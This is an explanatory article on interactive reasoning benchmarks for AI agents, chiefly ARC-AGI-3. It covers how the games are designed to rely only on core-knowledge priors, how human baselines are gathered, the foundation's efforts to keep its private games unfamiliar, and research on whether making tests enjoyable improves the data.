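# Interactive reasoning benchmarks for AI agents: how they are made solvable by people and how human baselines are measured

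## What an interactive reasoning benchmark is

An interactive reasoning benchmark tests how well a person or an AI system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions, and then act on them. The main example is ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence for AI. People play the same games to show that they can be solved and to provide results to compare with those of AI systems.

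In all such tests, the player looks at the screen, makes a move, sees what the move changed, and chooses again. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's launch paper for the benchmark of that name, describes an observation as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short sequence of such grids when something slides across the screen. The player has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player does, so there is no penalty for thinking slowly.

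An environment is one complete game, usually made of several levels. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses an action. In these benchmarks, it is usually a language model plus a harness, the software that passes observations to the model, stores its memory and may give it tools, such as a place to run code. An action is one move sent to the environment. Reasoning and tool calls between moves do not count as actions.

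*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as a tuple ⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩. S is the set of states the game can be in, A the available actions and O the possible observations. T gives the next state (or the odds of each next state) for a given state and action, and Ω gives what the player gets to see. The player can take the actions in A and sees observations from O, and has to work out T from them. In ARC-AGI-3, the winning condition is hidden too. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) covers six early games from the benchmark and reports that the only feedback was the completion of a level. Those games were deterministic, though, so the same action in the same state always had the same result.

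In an interactive test, the player's moves determine what information they get. Two people who have each made twenty moves in the same game may know quite different things about it, and one of them may know almost nothing. A static test, such as a picture puzzle or an exam paper, gives everyone all the information at the start, so they only have to work out the answer.

### The first minute of a game

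LS20 is one of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its name is only a code, and the start screen gives a new player little help. ARC Prize's start screen for FT09, another public game, reads "You need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal." The LS20 board then appears as a floor plan of corridors and walls, with a small blue and orange block, a white cross, and a black box with a blue figure inside. Another figure is in the lower left corner, and there is a bar at the edge.

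The picture alone does not show which of these things the player controls. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, gave ChatGPT a still image from an early version of LS20 and asked for a description. The model found the objects well enough, but it mistook the blue and orange block, which is the player's piece, for a container, a chest or a marked goal.

Pressing one key clears this up. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) prints the log of an AI agent's first move in what appears to be the same game, since the pieces match and both have seven levels. Before the move, the harness had listed its guesses, with an 80% probability that the block was the player and 75% that the bar showed how many moves were left. When the agent pressed "up", the block jumped five cells and two cells of the status display changed.

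The newcomer now wanders and eventually steps on the white cross, which turns the figure in the lower left corner. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) explains that this figure is a key, and that the player can enter the black box only when the key matches the figure inside it in shape, colour and orientation. On the first level, a single turn is enough. White frames light up around both figures, the player walks into the box, and level 2 begins. If the bar runs out first, the player loses a life. In the six complete human recordings that Aioanei and colleagues replayed on the game's own code, the first level took between 13 and 39 actions. The typical pause between actions in their wider set of recordings was around half a second, so a player can finish the level within a minute.

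Later levels build on the first. Level 2 needs three turns of the key and has tiles that refill the bar, level 3 adds a tile that changes the key's colour, and level 7 has a fog that hides everything more than twenty cells away. A player who finished level 1 by accident, without noticing what the cross does, will have to find out on level 2.

By then, an attentive player has a small theory of the game: one block is the player, the cross turns the key, the key must match, and moves are limited. Such a theory is usually called a world model. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an agent's internal representation of an environment, including its objects, rules, dynamics and causal relations. If a game doesn't state its goal, the world model also includes the player's idea of the goal.

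### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Much of the reasoning behind ARC-AGI-3 goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. Chollet argued that the field should measure how systems acquire skill, rather than the skill itself, which it had been measuring by pitting machines against people at chess, Go or video games. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met (their generalization difficulty). By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

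Skill alone doesn't measure how well a system generalizes, because developers can raise it with more training data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores a dense enough sample of the situations in a video game, each with a suitable move. In a new situation, the system plays the move stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited training data, this method "solves" any video game with almost no ability to generalize. A real system, OpenAI Five, suggests the same problem. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the game Dota 2, but ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

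The tasks have to be unfamiliar to both the system and its developers. A developer who knows a task can solve it and write the solution into the program, and the result would then reflect the developer's intelligence rather than the system's.

Chollet argued that there is no absolute scale of intelligence, since every learner is good at some range of problems and poor outside it. People easily find a near-shortest route through a few points, for example, but when asked for the *longest* route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. A measure of intelligence therefore has to specify its range of tasks, and the human range is the only one that people are in a position to judge. A fair comparison between people and AI agents requires that both can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start from similar knowledge. The comparison is then of how much experience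 each needed. The obvious unit of experience in a turn-based game is the action, which *ARC-AGI-3* uses as its only stand-in for data, time, computation and risk.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival accounts of artificial general intelligence, warns that this definition is tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle that it may end up measuring only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Chollet had already conceded part of this in 2019. He meant the definition to be useful to researchers, not the only valid one, and acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that results on the accompanying test predicted success at anything else. The objection seems right that a high score shows only that a system can learn strange grid games as fast as people do. Finding out whether that ability carries over to an office or a laboratory would require testing it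 on something other than grid games.

### Earlier tests on Atari games

Games with human reference scores are older than any of this. From 2013 on, many researchers tested learning systems on a collection of Atari console games, and they came to report a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score)

On this measure, random play scores 0% and the human scores 100%. In DeepMind's 2015 work, which made the measure standard, the human was a professional games tester with about two hours of practice on each game. Machines have long scored higher than the tester. Rudakov and colleagues cite EfficientZero, a 2021 system that averaged 194.3% of the human score.

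A figure like that compares how well a trained system and a practised person play, but it doesn't measure how the person learned the game. The person's early confusion and deaths happen during the two hours of practice, before any score is recorded, whereas a first-time player's result includes them. Somebody who already knows LS20 goes straight to the white cross and then to the box, so their play doesn't show how quickly they figured out what the cross was for.

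The machines' side of the comparison had the same gap, and it was usually wider. Ying and colleagues point out that agents in this tradition often trained for millions or billions of steps in the same environments they were tested in. EfficientZero was an exception, with only two hours' worth of play per game, about as much as the tester. But the games still weren't new, because the same set had been in public use for years and developers could design their systems for it. ARC Prize's pre-launch page, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists the lack of a true hidden test set among the faults of the Atari era, along with a lack of attention to efficiency.

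### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's first attempt at a better test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), was static. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid, such as completing a symmetry or extending a line until it hits an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has three tries to build the output cell by cell. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the format but combined several rules in one task.

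Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 depend heavily on who is tested. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and together solved all of them. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that 1,729 online workers, given five tasks each, averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks, though 98.8% of those tasks were solved by at least one worker. The public tasks are, if anything, easier, so the gap of more than thirty points must come from the people and the conditions they worked in. "Human level" on this test could therefore mean either the two testers' scores or the online workers' average.

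The foundation ran its own study for ARC-AGI-2, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). The 407 participants worked alone at computers in a conference room and were paid $115 to $150 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. They made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles and got 62% right. Their performance had no clear relationship to occupation or to experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. The foundation then kept only evaluation tasks that at least two people had solved. The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is therefore true because of how the tasks were selected, but a typical participant fell well short of 100%.

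Neither version could test whether someone knows how to find things out. The puzzle's designer supplies demonstration pairs that are sufficient to solve it, so the test-taker never has to choose an experiment, set a goal, or change a plan after an unexpected result. Chollet called the format "overly limiting" in the paper that introduced it, and sketched an alternative in which test-takers could request new inputs, propose answers and get feedback for as long as they needed, and would be scored by how much feedback they used. ARC-AGI-3's count of actions is similar to that proposal. Writing about world models, Warrier and colleagues also argue that static puzzles can show that someone infers a rule from examples, but not that they can learn one by exploring.

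Efficiency was also a concern, and the percentage of tasks solved does not measure it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy on the static versions differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

### The interactive benchmarks

Several groups have since built tests around play. AutumnBench, by Warrier and colleagues, lets the player explore one of 43 small grid worlds with no goal or reward, then sets tasks that require an understanding of that world. *AI GameStore* (2026) draws on games that people play in ordinary life and aims to be a test that can keep growing. Learn2Play Bench also tests how players learn games. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 purpose-built environments and compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people playing the same games for the first time. The leading models scored below 1% in March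 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in one of two official test conditions.

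## How the games are designed

ARC-AGI-3's designers wanted the only difficulty in their games to be working out how an unfamiliar game works. Video games are usually also hard because they demand quick reactions and manual skill, and assume that the player knows what a heart or a skull on the screen means. An agent could fail such a game for any of these reasons, so the designers removed as many of these other difficulties as they could.

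### What the format leaves out

The games are turn-based, so they don't require quick reflexes. A language model may take a minute to give one answer, and in a real-time game that delay alone would make it lose. Players also can't act during animations, so good timing never helps.

The screen is simple for a similar reason. It is a grid of 4,096 cells, each with a whole number from 0 to 15 for its colour. A person sees coloured squares, and a program can read the same board exactly, without perspective, lighting or blur. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both choices follow from the principle that the challenge should lie in reasoning rather than perception. Some perception is still needed, because the numbers don't show which cells belong together as one object.

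The controls are few and mostly familiar. ARC Prize's *Actions*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, assigns four of the five keys to up, down, left and right, for which people can use the arrow keys or W, A, S and D. The fifth performs an action that depends on the game, such as rotating, selecting or attaching something. Each game has only some of these controls, and the interface shows which ones work. The foundation put three games online in an early trial in July 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that too many players were unsure which actions were valid and that players wanted a way to step back. The foundation then decided to mark the available controls and add an undo button to some games.

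In games that accept clicks, the interface does not show which of the 4,096 cells respond, and finding them is part of the game. The agent that won the preview competition clicked around one game to no effect for nearly 350 moves before it learned which cells responded.

The designers also kept chance out of the games. Every attempt in ARC-AGI-3 starts from exactly the same state, according to the description given to agents in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of the software around models. A player who tries something once therefore doesn't have to repeat it to see whether the result was due to chance.

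The ARC-AGI-3 games also leave out frequent feedback, and this omission makes them harder. The player learns only that a level is over. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, listed frequent rewards among the weaknesses of the old Atari tests. If the score rises with every small success, an agent can use it as a guide without discovering much about the game.

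### The rules for designers

The rule with the widest effect concerns what a player may need to know. Every game has to rely on Core Knowledge priors alone. The term comes from developmental psychology and covers basic notions that people share from early in life. *ARC-AGI-3* names four groups of them:

- Objects hold together and persist, and they can move, collide or hide one another.
- Shapes have simple geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and an inside and an outside.
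- Things obey simple physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing.
- Some things act with intent and pursue goals.

Designers may not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". People learn these from a particular culture, and a language model has been trained on more of that culture's writing than any person could read. A game with written signs would test reading as well as discovery, and would favour the model. The foundation uses a longer, informal name for each game internally, but the public sees only a four-character code, because the informal name might give away the goal or a rule.

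Because the games have no text, the first level has to serve as the tutorial. It is easy for both people and AI, and it shows the basic way of interacting with the game. The designers accept that an agent pressing keys at random will sometimes complete this level, but later levels have to withstand long runs of random play.

A game needs at least six levels. *Schema* (2026), which presents a harness for the benchmark, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or just over seven per game. A player who gets through the first level by accident still has to learn that level's rule on the next one, as in LS20.

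A game's levels must also differ in more than size. The foundation considers it a design mistake for a game to have only one mechanism, meaning one rule about what changes under what condition. Doubling the size of a maze, for example, makes the walk longer but adds nothing new to discover. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played the public games, and used the games' source code to list every mechanism. They found 354, of which 320 are necessary for finishing the games, or about 13 per game. The count includes very basic mechanisms, such as a wall stopping the player.

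Later levels become difficult because the player has to combine mechanisms. *ARC-AGI-3* rules out obscurity and growing complexity, which are easier ways to make a game hard. An obscure rule, such as a door that opens only after the seventeenth move, would stump nearly everyone, but getting past it would take more patience or luck than reasoning. If each mechanism is easy to grasp and only the combination is hard, a player who fails has probably failed at reasoning.

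People should be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes, and they can solve most of the games in a few minutes. The target on the foundation's pre-launch page, also called *ARC-AGI-3*, was shorter, with under a minute to learn a game and five to ten minutes to play it through. Short games cost less to test on people. The time limit also supports the rule about combination, because nobody can learn thirty new ideas in 20 minutes, so designers have to make hard levels by combining a few.

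### BP35, rule by rule

BP35, one of the public games, shows how this works. Liu and colleagues write a mechanism as a conditional update of the game's state:

C(x, a) = 1 ⟹ x′[V] = E(x, a)

Here x is the full state of the game, a is the player's action and x′ is the next state. C is the condition, which equals 1 when the mechanism applies. V is the part of the state that the mechanism changes, and E gives the new values of that part. They print four of BP35's mechanisms, which in plain words are:

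1. If the player presses left and the cell to the left is clear, the player's piece moves one cell left.
2. If the player presses left and a solid block is there, the piece stays in the same column.
3. If gravity points up and the cell above is clear, the piece moves up.
4. If the player clicks a green support, the support disappears.

In rule 3, for instance, C equals 1 when gravity points up and the cell above the piece is empty, V is the piece's vertical position, and E moves the piece up. The condition doesn't include a key press, so the piece rises whether or not the player wants it to.

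Players have little to discover in the first two rules, because everybody expects solid things to block each other. Rule 3 uses a familiar idea, gravity, but reverses its direction, and the rule's wording suggests that gravity can point in other directions too. Rule 4 needs a click, so a player who uses only the keys will never see it.

Now suppose the piece is pressed against a ceiling of solid blocks, with one green support in the ceiling two cells to the left. The player has to combine rules to get the piece through, first pressing left twice to move it under the support and then clicking the support. The click clears the cell above the piece, which meets the condition of rule 3, so the piece rises through the gap. Someone who knows the rules needs three actions. A newcomer needs extra actions to learn that the piece falls upwards and that green supports respond to a click.

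Previous knowledge doesn't always help. One participant thought an object in BP35 was a teleporting pipe like those in Nintendo's Mario games, tried to use it, and gave up the idea when the game didn't respond as expected.

### How the foundation made the games

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that human game designers made every environment by hand. In *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, a 2026 interview in the newsletter Push to Talk, Kamradt said the foundation hired eleven game developers. They started in Unity, a widely used game engine, but found it too slow to work with for such simple games, so the foundation wrote its own engine in Python. The target was at least 1,000 frames per second, which helps when automated checks play a game for a million moves.

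Each game went through four stages. It began as half a page of text, which the whole team criticised before anyone wrote code. The developer then built a prototype, and colleagues played it. Next, people who had never seen the game tried it, and if they couldn't beat it, the game went back for changes. A game that passed could then be sorted into the public or private sets.

Developers got the most done when they had three or four games under way at different stages, though the foundation had expected them to finish each game before starting the next. Coming up with an idea was often harder than programming it, and the foundation used its pre-launch page to ask the public for suggestions. It also asked for donations there, promising that each one above $5,000 would fund a new game. Kamradt said that hiring, motivating and sometimes firing developers took far more work than he had expected,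 and that the foundation had to change how it paid them halfway through. Replacing a set of games that has become too familiar is therefore slow and expensive.

### What Ying and colleagues ask of a novel game

Ying and colleagues, including Chollet, anticipated this problem in 2025. They listed three requirements for what they call "novel games" and argued that no fixed collection of games could keep meeting them.

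The first requirement is a new game structure. An unseen level of a familiar game doesn't count, nor does the same game with faster enemies. Some of the rules, object properties or consequences of actions should be hidden, so that the player has to experiment to find them. Ying and colleagues also want the rules of some games to change during play, so that the player has to notice and adjust. Other groups of games should share an abstract principle, such as the same laws of physics behind different objects and tasks. Testers could then see whether learning one game speeds up learning the next.

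The designers also want games that average people find intuitive and can learn. There are endless possible games with arbitrary rules, and this requirement narrows the choice to the kinds of world people can deal with. It also allows AI agents to be compared directly with people.

The last requirement is that the games be diverse. Some should be about space and objects, while others should require the player to guess what other characters believe and want. Games should also differ in how the player learns them. Some should come without instructions, and others with written rules, demonstrations, or characters the player can learn from.

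ARC-AGI-3 meets the first two requirements better than the last. Its games hide their rules and goals, and people can learn them quickly. But the games can't use language, so they can't include written rules or conversation. The foundation also requires each game to differ from the rest, which makes it hard to include games that share a principle.

Even a game that meets all three requirements stops being novel once people and AI systems have experience with it. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that a benchmark be a process that keeps generating new games. Designing each game from scratch gives the most control but takes a lot of work. It takes less to combine two existing games, or to change the rules, goal or number of players of one. AI GameStore similarly adapts games that people already play. Language models can also invent new mechanisms, and search algorithms can select for variety,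 difficulty and solvability. People would still have to check that the resulting games are learnable and worth playing.

The proposal conflicts with ARC-AGI-3 on familiarity. Ying and colleagues think knowing the original game gives players a helpful starting point, whereas the foundation tells its designers to avoid resemblance to existing games. A generator also doesn't by itself stop developers from training models for the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model repeatedly produce tasks like those in a benchmark, solve them, verify the solutions and train on the reasoning, until the model has covered most of what the benchmark could contain. This would be even easier with access to the benchmark's own generator. Each game would be new, but the model would have practised thousands of the same kind. To prevent that, the people running the benchmark would have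 to keep the generator secret or keep changing what it produces.

### Keeping the games unfamiliar

The foundation checks its games against one another with a test based on program length. Take two games, and let |A| and |B| be the lengths of two programs that each solve one of them. Let |AB| be the length of a single program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if the joint program is at least 50% shorter than the two separate ones put together:

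|AB| ≤ ½ (|A| + |B|)

If two games have much in common, their solutions can share code. For example, if each game needs a 200-line program and a single 200-line program can play both, the second game adds nothing new.

This threshold is very lenient, because two games can share most of their rules and still count as distinct. For example, two 200-line programs that share 150 lines would combine into one of 250 lines, and the games would pass. A program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so if A and B are the shortest possible programs, AB can't be shorter than the longer of the two. The right-hand side of the formula is the average of their lengths, which is never more than the longer one. The inequality can therefore hold only if all three lengths are equal, which means the second game needs no additional code. Programmers rarely write the shortest possible program, so in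 practice the test will catch some pairs that aren't identical. The test compares only games within the benchmark, so it can't detect a resemblance to a commercial game.

The foundation was also concerned that AI models would be trained on the games, or on many games like them. It believes this happened with the earlier benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 store their coloured grids as numbers, with a fixed colour for each number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt it used mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, but the model's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches both numbers to the right colours.

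*ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model. It shows that Gemini recognised the format, but not that it had already seen the particular task. The public ARC tasks had been online since 2019, and a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. The foundation also has a more serious suspicion, that leading models trained, intentionally or not, on such a dense sample of similar tasks that the private ones contained little that was new to them. One line of reasoning isn't enough to establish whether this happened. But keeping tasks secret gives little protection if they closely resemble the public ones, and the foundation concluded that private tasks have to differ from public ones in kind.

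The foundation divided ARC-AGI-3's 135 games into three sets. The 25 public games show people what the benchmark is like, and they are easier and meant to be more fun. The 55 semi-private games are for testing companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are fully private and decide the results of the foundation's competition, where entrants submit code and never see the games. The semi-private and fully private games together outnumber the public ones by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

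The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanisms with them. Lukas Donkers, the first developer the foundation hired, told Push to Talk that a system trained on the public games probably wouldn't do well on the private ones because they are too different. The foundation also published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves, which shows that a high public score is weak evidence of a system's ability.

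*Schema* notes that the foundation doesn't release the two private sets for general academic use, so the paper tested on the public games. The catalogue of 354 mechanisms also covers only those games. Outsiders therefore can't check the foundation's account of how different the private games are.

The split also can't stop a developer from training on imitations. The benchmark's documentation includes a guide to building new games with the foundation's engine and the complete code for a simple one, in which the player clicks randomly placed squares to remove them. A company could produce thousands of such games to train on. The foundation calls the result domain-specific overfitting and tries to limit it by giving official scores only to general models that the public can use. Kamradt said it also asks companies whether they trained on ARC, and how, which works only if they answer honestly.

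### Familiar ideas help models too

People find these games easy partly because they can guess how things work. Someone who sees what looks like a wall doesn't have to test every cell of it. But language models have learned many of the same expectations from human writing, so the rule that makes the games fair to people can also let a model work out a mechanism without experimenting.

Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They added code to the games that recorded when each mechanism first took effect, and compared this with when the player first showed a correct understanding of it. In 4.0% of the cases where both moments were recorded (57 of 1,425), people understood the mechanism before it took effect. One participant playing the game TU93 identified a green spot as the goal before the 14th action and reached it after the 23rd. For language models in three specially built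 harnesses, the share was between 7.3% and 11.3%.

Analogies to things outside the game were also common, occurring in 26% of human runs and 22% of these agents' successful runs. One agent compared the game LF52 to peg solitaire, and another interpreted FT09 by analogy with Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours. The designers had tried to avoid similarities with existing games, but evidently didn't always succeed.

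The difference between people and models is less certain than it appears from these figures. People don't say everything they think, while an agent often writes its guesses down, so the researchers had more chances to notice when an agent understood something early. Some early recognitions may also come from knowledge carried over from a previous level. Even the harness with the highest share of early recognitions identified almost nine in ten of the mechanisms it recognised only when they took effect or later, so the agents still had to discover most of the rules by playing.

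A wrong guess can badly mislead a model. Kamradt said that early models would decide they were playing Battleships or Pac-Man and then couldn't let go of the idea. Something similar happens outside games. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could discover scientific laws from measurements, using both real laws and versions altered with changed exponents or extra terms. Given measurements from four preset experiments, nine models found the exact form of an average of 58.6% of the well-known historical laws, but none of the altered versions. For laws from papers published after the models' training, the average was 21.3% for the real versions and 8.9% for the altered ones. When agents could choose their own experiments, GPT-6 Astra did best on the altered laws, finding 16.7% of the recent ones and 1.7% of the historical ones.

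Some of that drop may have occurred because altering a formula can also make it more complicated. But added complexity wouldn't explain why the models did worse on altered versions of famous laws than on altered versions of recent ones, when they had done so much better on the famous laws in their original form. The models' memory of the real laws seems to have interfered.

Liu and colleagues conclude that future games should defy familiar expectations, and *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) already includes deliberately counterintuitive rules. Such games would distinguish players who test their guesses from those who merely guess well. But people rely on the same expectations. If a designer reverses enough of them, the game is no longer intuitive, and a model's failure is weaker evidence of how far it falls short of ordinary human ability.

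Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) chose a different set of priors for *DiG-bench*. Their 70 games are short strings of text, because they think ARC-AGI-3 mixes rule discovery with visual ability and that its underlying ideas are fairly simple. As a check, they translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into their text format. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took, although it had scored only 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games.

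That seriously challenges the claim that ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning rather than perception, though the two results aren't directly comparable, because the semi-private games are harder than the public ones and the software around the model was different too. *ARC-AGI-3* also reports evidence in favor of the claim. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with one, which the foundation takes as proof that the model could perceive the board well enough. But that harness let the model run code on its record of the game, and the code may have handled part of the perception. On BP35, a game where the piece falls upwards, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

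The text games favor language models, which handle words well, over people, who can't use the spatial intuition that makes a grid easy to read. In one game, the meaning of each word is a clue to how the brackets around it work, and in another, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Finding the rules is still the main obstacle for Gemini, which won 18 of the 70 games without being told the rules and 69 when it had them. Every game has had at least one human winner on a first attempt, but Battleday and colleagues recruited partly from puzzle-solving communities and advised players to keep pen and paper at hand, and some games took people more than an hour.

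## Why the games are meant to be enjoyable

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted people to enjoy its games as well as solve them. On its pre-launch page, *ARC-AGI-3*, it asked the public for game ideas and listed "fun for humans" among the requirements. After the July 2025 trial of three games, it reported that most people beat the games and often enjoyed them, and that some kept practising until they reached the fewest possible moves. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2026* describes solving the games as "easy (and even fun) for humans". The foundation gave no enjoyment ratings with either statement, and the trial's players had chosen to play.

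A test designer could have three reasons to make a game enjoyable. People who enjoy a game may keep trying, so their results reflect ability more than boredom. They may also play without pay, which supplies far more data than a paid study can. And the games people choose to play may exercise skills they value, which would make popular games a good sample of what a generally intelligent system should be able to learn. There is good evidence that games attract volunteers and mixed evidence that fun improves the data. The idea that popular games sample valued skills is still supported mostly by argument rather than evidence.

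### Enjoyment and effort

Boredom can damage a study. *An Online Cross-Sectional Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) Positive Valence Assessment Study* (2026) tested people with severe mental illness online. Half of those who started dropped out, many of them when the tasks began, and participants described the tasks as boring and tedious. Paying people doesn't fully solve the problem, since a few of ARC-AGI-3's paid testers rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones.

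It is less clear that fun makes people perform better. Lumsden, Skinner and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The effects of gamelike features and test location on cognitive test performance*, using a simple task that lasted about 11 minutes. Participants had to press the space bar within 600 milliseconds when a green object appeared and do nothing when a red one did. One group did the plain task, another earned points for fast and accurate responses, and a third played a sheriff who had to shoot cowboys and spare civilians. The analysis covered 287 people, some in a laboratory and the rest online.

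Points made the task more enjoyable and left reaction times unchanged, but they didn't improve performance. People also enjoyed the cowboy version, but they responded more slowly and shot too many civilians. Their error rate when they should have held back was 28% higher than in the plain task. Lumsden and colleagues attributed this to the pictures, because a cowboy is harder to tell from a civilian than a green object is from a red one. ARC-AGI-3's bare coloured cells avoid this problem, so any fun has to come from the puzzle itself.

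Other research is just as mixed. *A Gamification Framework for Cognitive Assessment and Cognitive Training* lists studies in which game elements improved both engagement and data, others in which they improved only engagement, and one in which they made both worse. Many researchers don't check whether people had fun. *Measuring the Reliability of a Gamified Stroop Task* cites a review of 74 studies of gamelike attention tests, only 25 of which reported any evaluation of the gameplay.

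Enjoyment may help more with stamina. *Gamification and motivation* compared versions of a test in which people choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. People found the gamelike version more interesting, and their choices didn't differ much overall between versions. The paper suggests that a more engaging test could run for longer. Stamina matters more in a game with hidden rules than in pressing a space bar, because a player who gives up after five minutes may have been about to understand the rule. But neither experiment used a game with hidden rules, so the benefit for a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 is plausible but untested.

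There is better evidence about which games people enjoy. In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) analysed nearly 1.8 million player votes on the levels of a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game. They were testing theories that people enjoy making progress in learning, which players can't do when a level is too easy or too hard. In all three games, they found that people preferred levels of intermediate difficulty. Players also liked levels that were about as hard as they had expected, and they liked to succeed.

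These results give designers a practical reason to care about fun. If testers enjoy a game, it is probably neither trivial nor so obscure that they make no progress. Enjoyment is only a rough guide, though, because people can also enjoy a level just because they win.

### What volunteers can supply

Gundry and Deterding (2019), in *Validity Threats in Quantitative Data Collection With Games*, list access to many willing players among the main reasons scientists use games. One success is "Which English?", a grammar quiz that guessed where the player had learned English. People shared their results on social media, whether the guess was right or wrong, and so recruited more players. Almost 670,000 people supplied data (Long and colleagues, *How games can make behavioural science better*), a larger sample than any laboratory could have paid for.

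ARC-AGI-3 also drew volunteers, with over 1,200 people playing more than 3,900 games in the first month of the trial. The foundation still decided against using their results as the human baseline, because it couldn't be sure that a player's first recorded game was their first. Someone might have played anonymously before logging in. Volunteer data is therefore less useful for a benchmark that measures first encounters than for a grammar quiz, and making a game enjoyable worsens the problem because people are more likely to replay it.

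Gundry and Deterding warn that a game can attract a biased sample of volunteers, and that experience with its genre can distort the results. People who seek out abstract puzzles in their spare time are probably better at them than most. The foundation instead paid members of the public to come to a testing centre, and used the volunteers' games to study how the number of actions varied between levels.

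### Judging the benchmark by playing it

Most people who form an opinion of ARC-AGI-3 will have played only the public games, which the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, calls the benchmark's "front door". The foundation emphasized clarity and fun more in these games than in the harder private sets.

A visitor who finishes a few of the public games learns what it is like to work out a game without instructions, but not how hard the games used for official scores are. The visitor's impression also depends on which games they try. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the foundation's controlled tests, all ten people who tried R11L completed it, while only two of 14 completed BP35. The same caution applies to an AI agent's results on the public games, which the foundation never puts on its official leaderboard.

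### AI GameStore's argument from human games

Fun is one of several requirements for ARC-AGI-3, but it matters much more in *AI GameStore*, whose first author, Lance Ying, also led the work on "novel games". Ying's team wants to test AI systems on "all conceivable human games", meaning every game that people have designed or could design for people. The team calls this set the "Multiverse of Human Games" and weights each game by how likely people are to invent it and pass it on.

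The weighting leaves out games with arbitrary rules that nobody would want to play. Games that people make and spread are, by definition, games that at least some people can learn and enjoy.

According to the same argument, play helps many species to learn, and people build games as small versions of real activities, such as planning a campaign, finding a way through unknown territory or guessing what a rival intends. These games together should cover nearly every skill that people need. A system that could learn any of them as well as a typical person, given the same amount of play, would then need something close to the full range of human abilities.

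This is a good reason to test AI on many kinds of games, but games also spread for reasons that have little to do with useful skills, such as being relaxing, well advertised or already played by friends. Some abilities that people value highly, such as patience with a sick relative, rarely make a good game. The team's ranking of seven AI models closely matched their ranking on a broad index of other tests, with a correlation of 0.94. However, seven models are very few, and agreement with existing tests doesn't establish that the games cover what those tests miss.

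### From 7,500 listings to 100 games

AI GameStore rebuilds commercial games in simplified form because the originals are under copyright, run on many different systems and often move too fast for a language model.

The researchers started with 7,500 listings from Apple's App Store, taking the top 100 games in five categories in each of 15 countries. They added 500 games by independent developers from Steam, the computer game store. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which ones suited the benchmark. Each had to be playable within a few minutes, simple enough to write in JavaScript, possible to score with a number, and playable without much special knowledge, which ruled out poker. This left 100 games.

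For AI GameStore, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. Every version had to use only the keyboard, allow pauses, have several levels and give players enough lives to learn from their mistakes. A language model tested the code and fixed the bugs it found. A researcher then played the game and typed complaints or requests, and the model revised it. Each game took an average of 4.7 such rounds and about half an hour of work in all. ARC-AGI-3's hand-made games took far longer, so AI GameStore can replace familiar games much faster.

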